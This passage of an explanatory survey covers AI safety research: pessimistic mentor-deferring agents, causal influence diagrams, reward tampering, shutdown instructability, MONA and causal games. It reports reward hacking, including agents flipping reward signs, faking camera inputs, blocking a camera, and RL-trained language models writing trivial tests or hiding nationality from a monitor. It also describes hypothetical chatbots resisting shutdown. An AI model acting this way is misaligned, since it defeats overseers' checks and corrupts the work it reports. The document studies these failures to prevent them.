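Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, reviewed the design for the *Alignment Newsletter* in a comment on the post and made the same point about a wider family of proposals. He compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Such methods do not require specifying what people value, but it is unclear whether any of them can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah still saw an underrated idea in the design, which is that an AI system need only avoid "crazy high-impact things in new situations". He also noted that uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. In an earlier method called inverse reward design, an agent that meets an unfamiliar lava tile becomes unsure of the tile's reward, but avoids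 the tile only if it is also averse to risk.

### Tampering and milder pessimism

Cohen suspects that much less pessimism would be enough to prevent reward tampering. An agent might, for example, have two hypotheses about its reward. Under one, the reward reflects how satisfied the human operators are. Under the other, it is whatever somebody types on a certain keyboard. The agent could briefly seize the keyboard to find out which is true.

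Suppose honest work is worth 0.7 under both hypotheses, the agent forgoes one step's reward to run the test, and γ is 0.9. If reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, the agent returns to honest work after the test, and the plan is worth 0.63. If reward depends on the keyboard, the agent keeps control of it and earns 1 per step, and the plan is worth 0.9. An ordinary Bayesian agent that gives the two hypotheses equal weight expects 0.765 from the plan, so it runs the test. The pessimistic agent goes by the worst case, 0.63, which is less than the 0.7 from honest work, so it keeps working.

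The argument depends on the satisfaction hypothesis being among the collected models. If its program is 10 bits longer than the one for the keyboard hypothesis, and these are the only two hypotheses, β has to be a little above 0.999 for both to be collected. Nobody knows how large the difference would be for a real system, and a program for "how satisfied the operators are" may not be short. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as a motivation for pessimism and explicitly do not claim to have settled the matter.

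### The mentor's last step

Cohen and Hutter asked whether a sufficiently pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and found a small counterexample. The mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 0.5, so the mentor's policy is worth 0.75. In the limit, the agent has to match this value from every point in its history. Strictly alternating between heads and tails isn't enough, because with γ = 0.9 it is worth only about 0.74 when the next choice is tails. The agent therefore chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however high β is. An observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will eventually become 99% sure of it, but would probably never become that sure by watching the mentor.

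This departure from the mentor is welcome because heads is the better choice, but the example also exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. The observer becoming 99% sure is itself an unprecedented event, and it happens with probability 1. If β is high enough, the mentor rather than the agent will almost certainly make the decisive choice. The agent's choices bring the observer close to 99% certainty, and then an ordinary flip by the mentor completes the event.

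A physical version would be a robot that stacks pallets higher and higher and then hands over to a mentor, whose next pallet topples the stack. Cohen replies to this kind of worry that "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, so the theorem can cover it. But a program that recognises this event has to predict the future, and it may exceed the limits on time and memory even if detecting E itself takes little of either.

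The mentor therefore has to be safe in whatever situations the agent creates, as well as in familiar ones. But the mentor does not have to supervise the agent; it is enough that the mentor would not cause the harm. Many other designs rely on a person to watch the agent and step in when something looks dangerous, which fails if the person misses the danger.

Precedents also weaken the guarantee. If the mentor once knocks over a stack, the corresponding twin makes a false prediction and drops out, and the theorem no longer protects against toppled stacks. It still covers narrower events, such as toppling a stack onto a person, but these take more bits to describe and so require a higher β. Only events in the agent's own history count as precedents, so a harm that is common in the outside world is still unprecedented for an agent that has never been involved in one.

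The theorem also applies to harmless novelty as well as harmful novelty. "The agent has reached its millionth step" is a simple event that has never happened before, and every possible action makes it happen. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will therefore almost certainly defer to the mentor at step one million. Only finitely many events are simple enough to cause such an interruption at any given β, but their number grows quickly as β approaches 1.

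Finally, the true environment has to be in the agent's set of world-models. As with AIXI, a world that contains the agent's own computer may not be in that set, because the agent's planning takes more computation than any model in the set.

### Attempts to build one

The idealised agent works in practice only with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter's procedure for a nearly optimal version enumerates every possible future up to some horizon. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes about 5 × 10³⁹ futures. The main reasons Cohen listed for "pessimism about pessimism" were this amount of computation, the doubts about usefulness, and the risk that any workable approximation would ruin the safety results.

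Cohen's own attempt used Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. A pessimistic agent needs this measure to tell which bad outcomes are still plausible. When Hear This Idea asked in 2023 for a problem Cohen was stuck on, Cohen named this one and said that "something's not working". The obstacle was partly speed, since doubling the data requires eight times as much computation with the standard method. Cohen's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, describes a version in which doubling the data only slightly more than doubles the computation. ML Anthology's page *Cohen, Michael K* lists a 2022 paper on this version with Samuel Daulton and Osborne. The method clearly outperformed other fast methods on standard prediction tasks, but those tasks test one component of a pessimistic agent,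 not the whole agent.

The program in j-bernardi's public code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, keeps a range of estimates of each action's future reward and plans with a low one, without using world-models. The contributors have got this to work only in environments with a finite number of states, the simple setting that Cohen and Hutter wanted their theory to go beyond. They list one neural-network version as unfinished, and have put another on hold along with a faithful Bayesian version.

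Another idea from the forum post was to replace the search over world-models with an adversary, a program that looks for a simple model fitting past observations but making the agent's plan look bad. Cohen told Hear This Idea that Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes had built something very similar without having read the paper. Their system, RAMBO, trains one neural network as a policy to get reward and another as a model of the environment to reduce that reward while still fitting the recorded data. They tested it on offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data and cannot experiment. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version would be both safe and superhuman. That goes far beyond the evidence, because the theorem assumes an exhaustive search, and a neural network searching for bad outcomes can miss the one that matters.

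*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later forum post by one of the paper's authors, develops the adversarial version into a general method. The adversary chooses a model that predicts rewards as low as possible while fitting the data only slightly worse than the best available model. The agent trains entirely inside this model, so it can try out unfamiliar actions there. If every recorded lie led to the lowest possible reward, the adversary can choose a model in which all lies do, including those no human would detect, and the agent learns not to lie.

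The post also applies the idea to a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. A system guards a diamond, and its developers want it to report truthfully whether the diamond is still there. But training on human labels may produce a reporter that repeats what a person watching the cameras would believe, which would be wrong if a thief fooled the cameras. The pessimistic solution is to take many reporters that all fit the training data and raise the alarm if any of them reports a theft, which works as long as at least one is honest.

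An adversary with too much freedom can always find some reason to expect disaster, such as the post's example of a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. One suggested remedy is to be pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie, and to plan normally otherwise. This would probably make the agent more useful, but the designers would again have to decide in advance which dangers matter. The 2020 theorem was attractive because it did not require this. The post adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism at least fails gracefully.

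### Asking for help without a prior

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) keep the mentor but drop the Bayesian approach. They object that it needs a prior that contains the true world-model, at least approximately, and an environment simple enough for the agent to update its beliefs. In their set-up, the agent receives an input in each round and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. An average payoff of 0.999 would be excellent by the usual standards, but the agent would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 700 rounds.

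Instead of using a prior, Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did for another input, its payoff differs from what the mentor's action for the present input would give by at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. They prove that even under this assumption, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, their algorithm brings both the rate of asking and the total added risk of catastrophe to zero as the number of rounds grows. The similarity assumption fails wherever a tiny difference between two situations turns a safe action into a disastrous one.

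In that model, the agent's score compares it with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so the score leaves out the harm the agent does by steering itself into worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to environments where actions can have permanent effects. Under standard assumptions, both the number of queries and the agent's total shortfall grow more slowly than the number of steps. The guarantee applies to environments where what happens next depends only on the present state, an assumption that Cohen and Hutter had dropped.

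## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram (2019–2025)

The proofs about the sealed room and the pessimistic agent each concern one specially designed agent, while causal influence diagrams apply much more widely. These diagrams show what affects what, what an agent can observe and what it maximises. Researchers can use the arrows alone to rule out some incentives, for example by checking whether an agent could have any reason to influence a user's opinions or its own reward function.

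Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved the main results in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Ryan Carey was the Oxford author. Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind, and Eric Langlois at DeepMind and the University of Toronto. The paper merges a 2019 preprint led by Everitt with a 2020 preprint led by Carey. Carey later wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis in statistics on the subject, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024).

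### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes (squares) are the agent's choices, utility nodes (diamonds) are the quantities whose expected sum it maximises, and chance nodes (circles) are all the other variables. An arrow from a variable into a chance or utility node means that the variable may directly affect that node. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses, and its policy can use no other information. The arrows never form a loop. Leaving an arrow out is a strong claim because it rules out any direct effect.

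One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its diagram has these arrows:

- original opinion → system's estimate of that opinion → choice of posts
- original opinion → later opinion
- choice of posts → later opinion → clicks
- choice of posts → clicks

Influence runs only forwards, so the posts can affect the later opinion but not the original one, but information can also run backwards. For any given choice of posts, the estimate helps to predict the later opinion, because both depend on the original opinion. Someone who already knows the original opinion learns nothing more about the later one from the estimate. Knowing a common cause therefore blocks the flow of information, and so does knowing the middle of a chain. Observing a common effect can instead connect causes that might otherwise be unrelated. For example, if a user now opposes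 a new road and the posts were neutral, the user probably opposed it before. These rules are called d-separation.

### Four concepts in one recommender

The diagram contains no numbers. Suppose half of the users support the road and half oppose it, and the system's estimate is right 80% of the time. The system can show a supportive, an opposing or an alarming batch of ten posts. The supportive and opposing batches get 6 clicks from each user who agrees with them and 2 from each user who disagrees, and they change nobody's mind. The alarming batch turns half of the road's supporters into opponents. Each opponent, including the new ones, then clicks on 6 of its posts, and the remaining supporters click on none.

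For users the system takes to be supporters, the supportive batch is best, averaging 5.2 clicks. For apparent opponents, the opposing batch also averages 5.2, but the alarming batch leaves 90% of them opposed and averages 5.4. The best policy averages 5.3 clicks and relies on changing some people's minds.

A variable has *value of information* if observing it before the decision would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. Without its estimate, the system's best option would be to show everyone the alarming batch, for an average of 4.5 clicks. The estimate raises that average by 0.8, to 5.3, and seeing the original opinion directly would raise it by another 0.7, to 6. To apply the graphical criterion, a researcher adds an arrow from the variable to the decision. The variable can have value only if it still carries information about a utility that the decision affects, given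 the decision and everything else the agent observes.

There is a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would change the decision in some circumstances. The recommender has a response incentive on the original opinion, even though it never sees that opinion, because the opinion affects the estimate. The criterion is that a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after deleting the arrows from any observations that are useless to the agent.

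*Value of control* is what an agent would gain if it could decide how a variable gets its value. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes an older definition, the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. In the example, controlling the original opinion, the estimate or the later opinion would bring the average to 6. The criterion is that the same pruned diagram contains a directed path from the variable to a utility node.

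No wizard is available to the recommender, which cannot change the original opinion or the estimate. An *instrumental control incentive* covers only variables that the agent can influence as a means to utility. Its definition compares two expected utilities under an optimal policy:

E[U] and E[U, with X as it would have been under another decision d]

If these differ for some d under every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. For an apparent opponent, the alarming batch gets 5.4 clicks. It would get 4.8 if the user saw it but held the opinion that the opposing batch would have produced. The 0.6 difference comes entirely from the change in the user's opinion.

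| Concept | Graphical criterion | Nodes that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Still informative about utility, given the decision and other observations | Original opinion, estimate |
| Response incentive | Path from the variable to the decision, after pruning | Original opinion, estimate |
| Value of control | Path from the variable to utility, after pruning | Original opinion, estimate, later opinion, clicks |
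| Instrumental control incentive | Path from the decision through the variable to utility | Later opinion, clicks |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these criteria are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Sound means that if a variable fails the criterion, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. Complete means that if a variable passes, at least one choice of numbers does produce it, so no stricter test based on the arrows alone could be correct. A path from the posts through opinions to clicks therefore shows only that an incentive to change opinions is possible. If the alarming batch changed nobody's mind, for example, the incentive would disappear even though the arrows stayed the same.

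The four concepts are easy to confuse. In another of the paper's examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Knowing an applicant's race would add nothing once the school is known, so race has no value of information. But every optimal prediction responds to race through the school, so there is a response incentive on race. Hiding the school from the university removes the response incentive, but race then has value of information. Under one standard definition of fairness, a prediction is unfair if it would change if the applicant's race were different. By that definition, every optimal policy is unfair exactly when there is a response incentive on race.

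### Changing the objective

To stop the recommender from manipulating opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts the clicks from the user's original opinion, so the diagram has no path from the later opinion to the reward. For an apparent opponent, the alarming batch now scores 4.8 and the opposing batch 5.2, so the system shows the opposing batch. It gets 0.2 fewer real clicks per apparent opponent as a result. The prediction has to reflect the user's original opinion, so the designers might train the model on posts they offered one at a time.

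Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected to this redesign in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). Posts that suit a user's present opinions may also change those opinions. Suppose opponents of the road click on 7 alarming posts and supporters click on 1. With opinions held fixed, the alarming batch scores 5.8 for an apparent opponent, more than the opposing batch, so the redesigned system shows it. This still turns people against the road, even though the system gets no reward for changing their opinions.

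The objection shows that removing an incentive may leave the harm in place, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns influence used as a means. The 2020 preprint used the name "control incentive", and the word "instrumental" was later added to distinguish it from control as a side effect. A later version of that preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, added an "impact incentive" for side effects of optimal behaviour.

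### Tampering with the reward function

To check for a reward tampering incentive, one looks for a path from an action through the reward function to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. Passing the user's square corrects this mistake. Two other squares flip the sign of the reward, one for rocks and one for diamonds. An ordinary RL agent makes both rewards positive and collects everything. With two rocks and a diamond in the goal area, it earns 3 per step, whereas the intended reward function would give −1.

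One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to judge every imagined future by its current reward function. The agent then sees no appeal in switching to a function that would give higher rewards. But its later actions will follow whatever function it has by then, and the result depends on whether the agent takes this into account.

An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function has a reason to protect its present one, since a changed function would lead to later actions that score badly by the present one. On the grid, this agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another kind of agent plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions. No path then runs through future reward functions, so the agent neither avoids the user nor flips the signs. The user, who stands in its way, corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. However, this agent also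 does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents. The training algorithm may determine which kind of agent results. The paper suggests that Q-learning, a common RL method, may produce agents that ignore future changes, while some versions of a similar method called SARSA may produce agents that anticipate them.

The result for the agent that ignores changes assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not its own contents. The first assumption would fail if other people or programs could inspect the function. An agent might then rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues remark that such assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal model, which is a point in the method's favour.

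Another approach treats everything the user does as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function. Since the agent cannot change what the user really wants, its only incentive is to make the evidence more informative. That incentive might still lead it to interrogate the user by force. The designers also have to specify how the evidence relates to the user's wishes, and an agent with a bad specification could ignore a correction it should accept.

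### Tampering with what the reward function sees

None of these remedies helps when the agent leaves the reward function intact but falsifies the inputs to it. In another version of the grid, the agent can attach fake diamonds to its camera lens. In the diagram, the path runs from the action through the camera's view to the reward.

Everitt and colleagues return here to Hibbard's idea of basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Fake diamonds don't fool an agent that remembers putting them there. They add two conditions that Hibbard's original argument lacked. The agent has to plan as if its present model will remain in use, because otherwise it might tamper with the model that forms its beliefs. The reward function also has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues leave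 open how to write a good reward function and whether anyone can train one to interpret a learned model's beliefs this well, which is an empirical question.

### Ignoring one path on purpose

The redesigned recommender and the agent that keeps to its present reward function both hold some variable fixed while planning. Sebastian Farquhar, who held posts at both Oxford and DeepMind, turned this into a general method with Carey and Everitt in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The method is for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

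The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate variable would develop if the agent took that action. They then score every possible action as if the variable had developed that way. The agent still observes the variable's real value and can adapt to it, but is not rewarded for changing it.

In a small test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes and earns 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce that score to −1. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay put, so the short way looks blocked and it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to set such a penalty.

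Farquhar and his co-authors also trained simulated recommenders for ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good recommendations. Three variants of the method slowed preference drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences drifted somewhat even under random recommendations, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

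The method therefore needs the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. This condition restates Armstrong and Gorman's objection. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove and that several earlier proposals relied on it implicitly. For plans of more than one step, experiments also generally cannot measure an action's effect along chosen paths only, so the designers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

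### Defining human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, applied causal models to shutdown. Their example is a chatbot that maximises the time a person spends talking to it. It could talk the person out of leaving, or open a new window when told to stop. They define an agent as "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created shut down.
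- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect it to be better for them than continuing.
- Caution: shutting down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Without the caution condition, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would never switch it off. Together, the conditions guarantee that the human does not lose on average. In every situation, either continuing is at least as good as shutting down, or the human asks for shutdown and gets it. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and under the caution condition, that outcome is worth at least zero on average.

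An agent could also shut down at the right times without obeying. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but still works out what the user values and stops when it should. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give the worst possible result. An agent is non-obstructive if, after a change in the human's values and requests, the human would still do at least as well as under shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This largely confirmed a conjecture by the safety researchers Alex Turner and Michael Dennis.

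The definitions made it possible to compare older designs for agents that accept shutdown:

- Utility indifference pays the agent exactly enough compensation to make it indifferent to a shutdown request. Such an agent has no reason to prepare for one, and might create helper programs that keep running.
- Causal indifference has the agent plan for both possible instructions while ignoring its own influence over which one comes. This solves the problem of helpers, but nothing ensures that the human is well informed.
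- In cooperative inverse RL, the agent tries to learn and serve the human's values. It may ignore an instruction if it starts with wrong beliefs about those values.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It needs the human's true utility function to check vigilance and caution, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could have the agent maximise it directly. For now, the paper is more useful as a standard for judging other methods than as a method for designing agents.

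### MONA

The criterion for instrumental control has also shaped a method for training language models. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, all at Google DeepMind, proposed "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets reward hacks that take several steps, such as first disabling a sensor and then exploiting the fact that it is off. Ordinary RL reinforces the first step because of the reward that follows later. MONA trains each action only on its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future:

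choose the action that maximises (immediate reward + approval)

The overseer must not base this approval on what actually happens afterwards. Cohen's boxed agent was also short-sighted, but it planned over a whole episode and needed a sealed room.

The theorem follows from the diagram. In ordinary RL, paths run from each action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on all of them. In MONA's diagram, the only utility nodes for an action are its immediate reward and approval. No path to them runs through later states or rewards, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later hack. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

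Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary RL trained the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate high-quality tests.

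In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the score of the model trained with ordinary RL fell sharply. MONA's score barely changed and was about the best possible without using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but it seems to have made little difference. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, and the model trained with ordinary RL still hid nationality instead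 of stating it.

The third environment was a grid where a camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling into a hole. The agent got a reward of 1 for each box it pushed in. An ordinary agent with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which made blocking the camera more likely.

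In a further test on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished the job, and the score of its decision served as the approval. The hidden signals returned because approval now depended on results. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone applying the method, since scoring steps by their results is a common way to generate feedback automatically.

An agent trained with MONA does not learn strategies whose merits the overseer cannot see in advance. The paper's example is Move 37, which baffled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the long-run value of taking it and then handing over to an expert, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Cohen's agents that learn from mentors have similar guarantees. A MONA agent can still hack its reward in a single step, for example by writing code that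 recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

The evidence comes from short tasks, and both language-model environments had only two steps. The researchers also built an auction to test whether agents would collude, but ordinary RL never converged on collusion there, so the auction could not show whether MONA prevents it. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a short-sighted agent could still take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good in itself.

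### How far a diagram can be trusted

Someone has to draw the diagram, and the proofs assume it is correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers already know many of the arrows because they chose the objective and the inputs. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, but less true of the arrow from posts to opinions. Wrongly omitting an arrow is dangerous because reassuring conclusions depend on arrows being absent. Deciding what counts as tampering also takes judgement. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the squares that flip a sign are a reward function only because the researchers define them that way.

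Even a correct diagram can mislead because an agent plans with the model it has learned, as Cohen's boxed agent showed. MONA partly avoids this problem because its diagram describes how training assigns credit to actions, which the developers control. But the trained policy may have picked up goals from elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model whose developers gave it a "character" might pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

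The four criteria also assume one decision and an optimal agent. Researchers can analyse a longer task by fixing the agent's later policy or by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. With several agents, the theory has to be extended to games. The assumption of optimality is harder to work around. Some trained systems may be too weak to exploit an incentive that a diagram correctly identifies, and others may repeat behaviour learned in training that no longer serves their objective. The arrows also do not show how strong an incentive is. In the road example, the gain from changing an apparent opponent's mind was 0.6 clicks, but it could have been 0.006 with the same diagram.

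Researchers were still using the diagrams in 2026. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem behind the guarded diamond, how to get a system to report what it knows. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls the method "descriptive" because it is used to derive an agent's incentives from a given causal graph. Su instead proposes building incentives into an agent's working conditions, such as its computing budget and permissions. "Descriptive" fits the four criteria but not path-specific objectives or MONA, where researchers changed the training objective to remove an incentive.

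In Su's own experiment, which consisted of 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A researcher who had drawn those incentives as a utility node in the causal diagram would have expected one. Changing the resources that the models actually received raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

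## Causal models of games with several agents (2021–2025)

The incentive criteria for causal influence diagrams assume a single agent. With several agents, what each has reason to do depends on what the others will do, and a change to the environment can alter every agent's policy. For example, a firm that screens job applicants with an algorithm has to expect applicants to adapt to it. In 2023 Hammond and colleagues published a framework for such cases, called causal games.

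The framework builds on multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch set out in 2003 as an efficient way to represent and solve games. These diagrams are like single-agent ones, except that each decision node and utility node belongs to a particular agent. Koller and Milch needed the arrows only to describe probabilities, but in a causal game the arrows must also show what would change if somebody intervened from outside.

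Solving a game usually means finding a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent could raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy. Many games have several equilibria, and the theory often does not determine which one the agents will reach.

### A hiring game with three equilibria

The running example in the 2023 paper comes from a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not whether the worker is lazy, and it decides whether to offer a job. The payoffs are:

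- The worker gets 5 for a job offer. University costs a hard-working worker 1 and a lazy worker 2.
- The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. Rejecting a hard-working worker costs it 1, and rejecting a lazy one costs nothing.

University does not make anyone a better employee in this model, so a degree matters to the firm only as evidence of whether the worker is hard-working. If the firm believes the worker is hard-working with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) from hiring and −p from rejecting. Hiring is therefore at least as good as rejecting when p is 1/3 or more.

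The game has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degrees | Nobody | Everyone without a degree (its rule for graduates can be anything) | 5 |
| Some degrees | Half of the hard-working, none of the lazy | Every graduate and 80% of the others | 4 |
| All degrees | Everyone | Every graduate (it would hire a non-graduate at most 60% of the time) | 3.5 |

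In the "some degrees" equilibrium, the least obvious of the three, a hard-working worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one, and so is willing to do either. A lazy worker gets 3 with a degree and 4 without, and so doesn't get one. One-third of the workers without degrees are then hard-working, which is exactly the firm's threshold, so the firm is willing to hire some of them and reject others. The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 in all three equilibria, so it gains nothing from the degrees that workers pay for.

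### Predictions, interventions and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl, whose work underlies most modern causal modelling, distinguished three levels of causal question. In the "some degrees" equilibrium, three similar-sounding questions about the worker's payoff have three different answers:

- **Prediction.** What can a worker who went to university expect? Only hard-working people go, and the firm hires them all, so the answer is 4.
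- **Intervention.** What could a worker expect if somebody forced them to go, without the firm knowing? This worker is as likely to be lazy as hard-working, so university costs 1.5 on average, and the answer is 3.5.
- **Counterfactual.** What would a worker who did not go have got by going? Two-thirds of such workers are lazy, so university would have cost 1.67 on average, and the answer is about 3.33.

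Koller and Milch's diagrams can be used to answer only the prediction question. The intervention requires causal arrows, and the counterfactual requires a *structural causal game*, in which the modeller moves all randomness into background variables, one for each ordinary variable, so that they determine everything else. To answer a counterfactual, the modeller uses the observation to update the probabilities of the background variables, makes the imagined change, and computes the result. In the example, learning that the worker stayed away raises the probability of laziness to two-thirds, and this probability carries over to the imagined world in which the worker goes.

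Agents that choose at random complicate these steps. Suppose the firm hires 80% of non-graduates and happened to reject this one. The rule supplies only probabilities, which infinitely many deterministic mechanisms could produce, so it does not determine whether the firm would also have rejected the same worker under a slightly different rule. Hammond and colleagues assume that the firm makes an independent random draw for every rule and every situation, so the result of one draw gives no information about another. This is a reasonable default when nobody knows how the agent randomises, but a different assumption can give a different answer.

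When nobody knows which equilibrium the agents will reach, the answer to a question is a set of values. A worker who went to university has an expected payoff of 4 or 3.5, with the "no degrees" equilibrium excluded because it contains no such workers. For the counterfactual, Hammond and colleagues give 3.5 as the only answer, which doesn't follow from the equilibria they list. The answer is 3.33 in the "some degrees" equilibrium and anything from −1.5 to 3.5 in the "no degrees" equilibrium, depending on how the firm would treat a graduate.

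### Why it matters who knows about an intervention

An ordinary diagram does not show how the firm would react if it learned that somebody was forcing workers to go to university. To represent such reactions, Hammond and colleagues give each ordinary variable a new parent, called a mechanism variable, that determines how the variable gets its value. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism variable holds the probabilities or payoffs, such as the share of workers who are hard-working. For a decision node, it holds the decision rule, which is the part of an agent's policy that covers that one decision.

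Arrows between mechanism variables show what an agent takes into account when it chooses a decision rule. The firm's rule depends on the share of hard-working people and on the worker's rule, because both affect what the firm can infer from a degree. The worker's rule also depends on the firm's. Arrows in this layer can therefore form loops, unlike those in the ordinary layer. Standard causal models assume that mechanisms do not influence one another, which is not true when agents act strategically.

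With the extra layer, the model can represent two kinds of intervention, which Hammond and colleagues call pre-policy and post-policy. In a pre-policy intervention, the agents learn of a change before they choose their policies, so the modeller changes a mechanism variable and lets them respond. In a post-policy intervention, the agents don't learn of the change in time, so the modeller changes an ordinary variable and leaves the policies as they were. A published regulation would usually be pre-policy, and a covert test of a system already in use would be post-policy.

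One of the paper's interventions is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university whatever their temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree no longer tells it anything. It hires everyone, because half of all workers are hard-working and its threshold is one-third. Workers then get 5 minus an average university cost of 0.75, or 4.25. The table compares this with a secret lottery, and with forcing everyone to go:

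| | Firm knows | Secret, from "no degrees" | Secret, from "some degrees" | Secret, from "all degrees" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to go | 3.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lottery sends half | 4.25 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 |

The ranges are wide because, in some equilibria, part of the firm's hiring rule is never used. When nobody has a degree, the firm loses nothing by having a policy of rejecting all graduates. Workers who are secretly sent to university then bear the cost and get no job. If the firm knows in advance that workers will be sent, it has to work out a sensible rule for graduates, and the problem disappears.

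When a counterfactual involves a change that agents know about, the modeller must also decide how much of the agents' actual behaviour carries over into the imagined world. One approach is to solve the changed game from scratch. Another is to keep every decision rule that the change could not have affected. Hammond and colleagues use the first in their examples because it is simpler, although it can discard information, and they provide an algorithm for the second.

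### Relevance, subgames and empty threats

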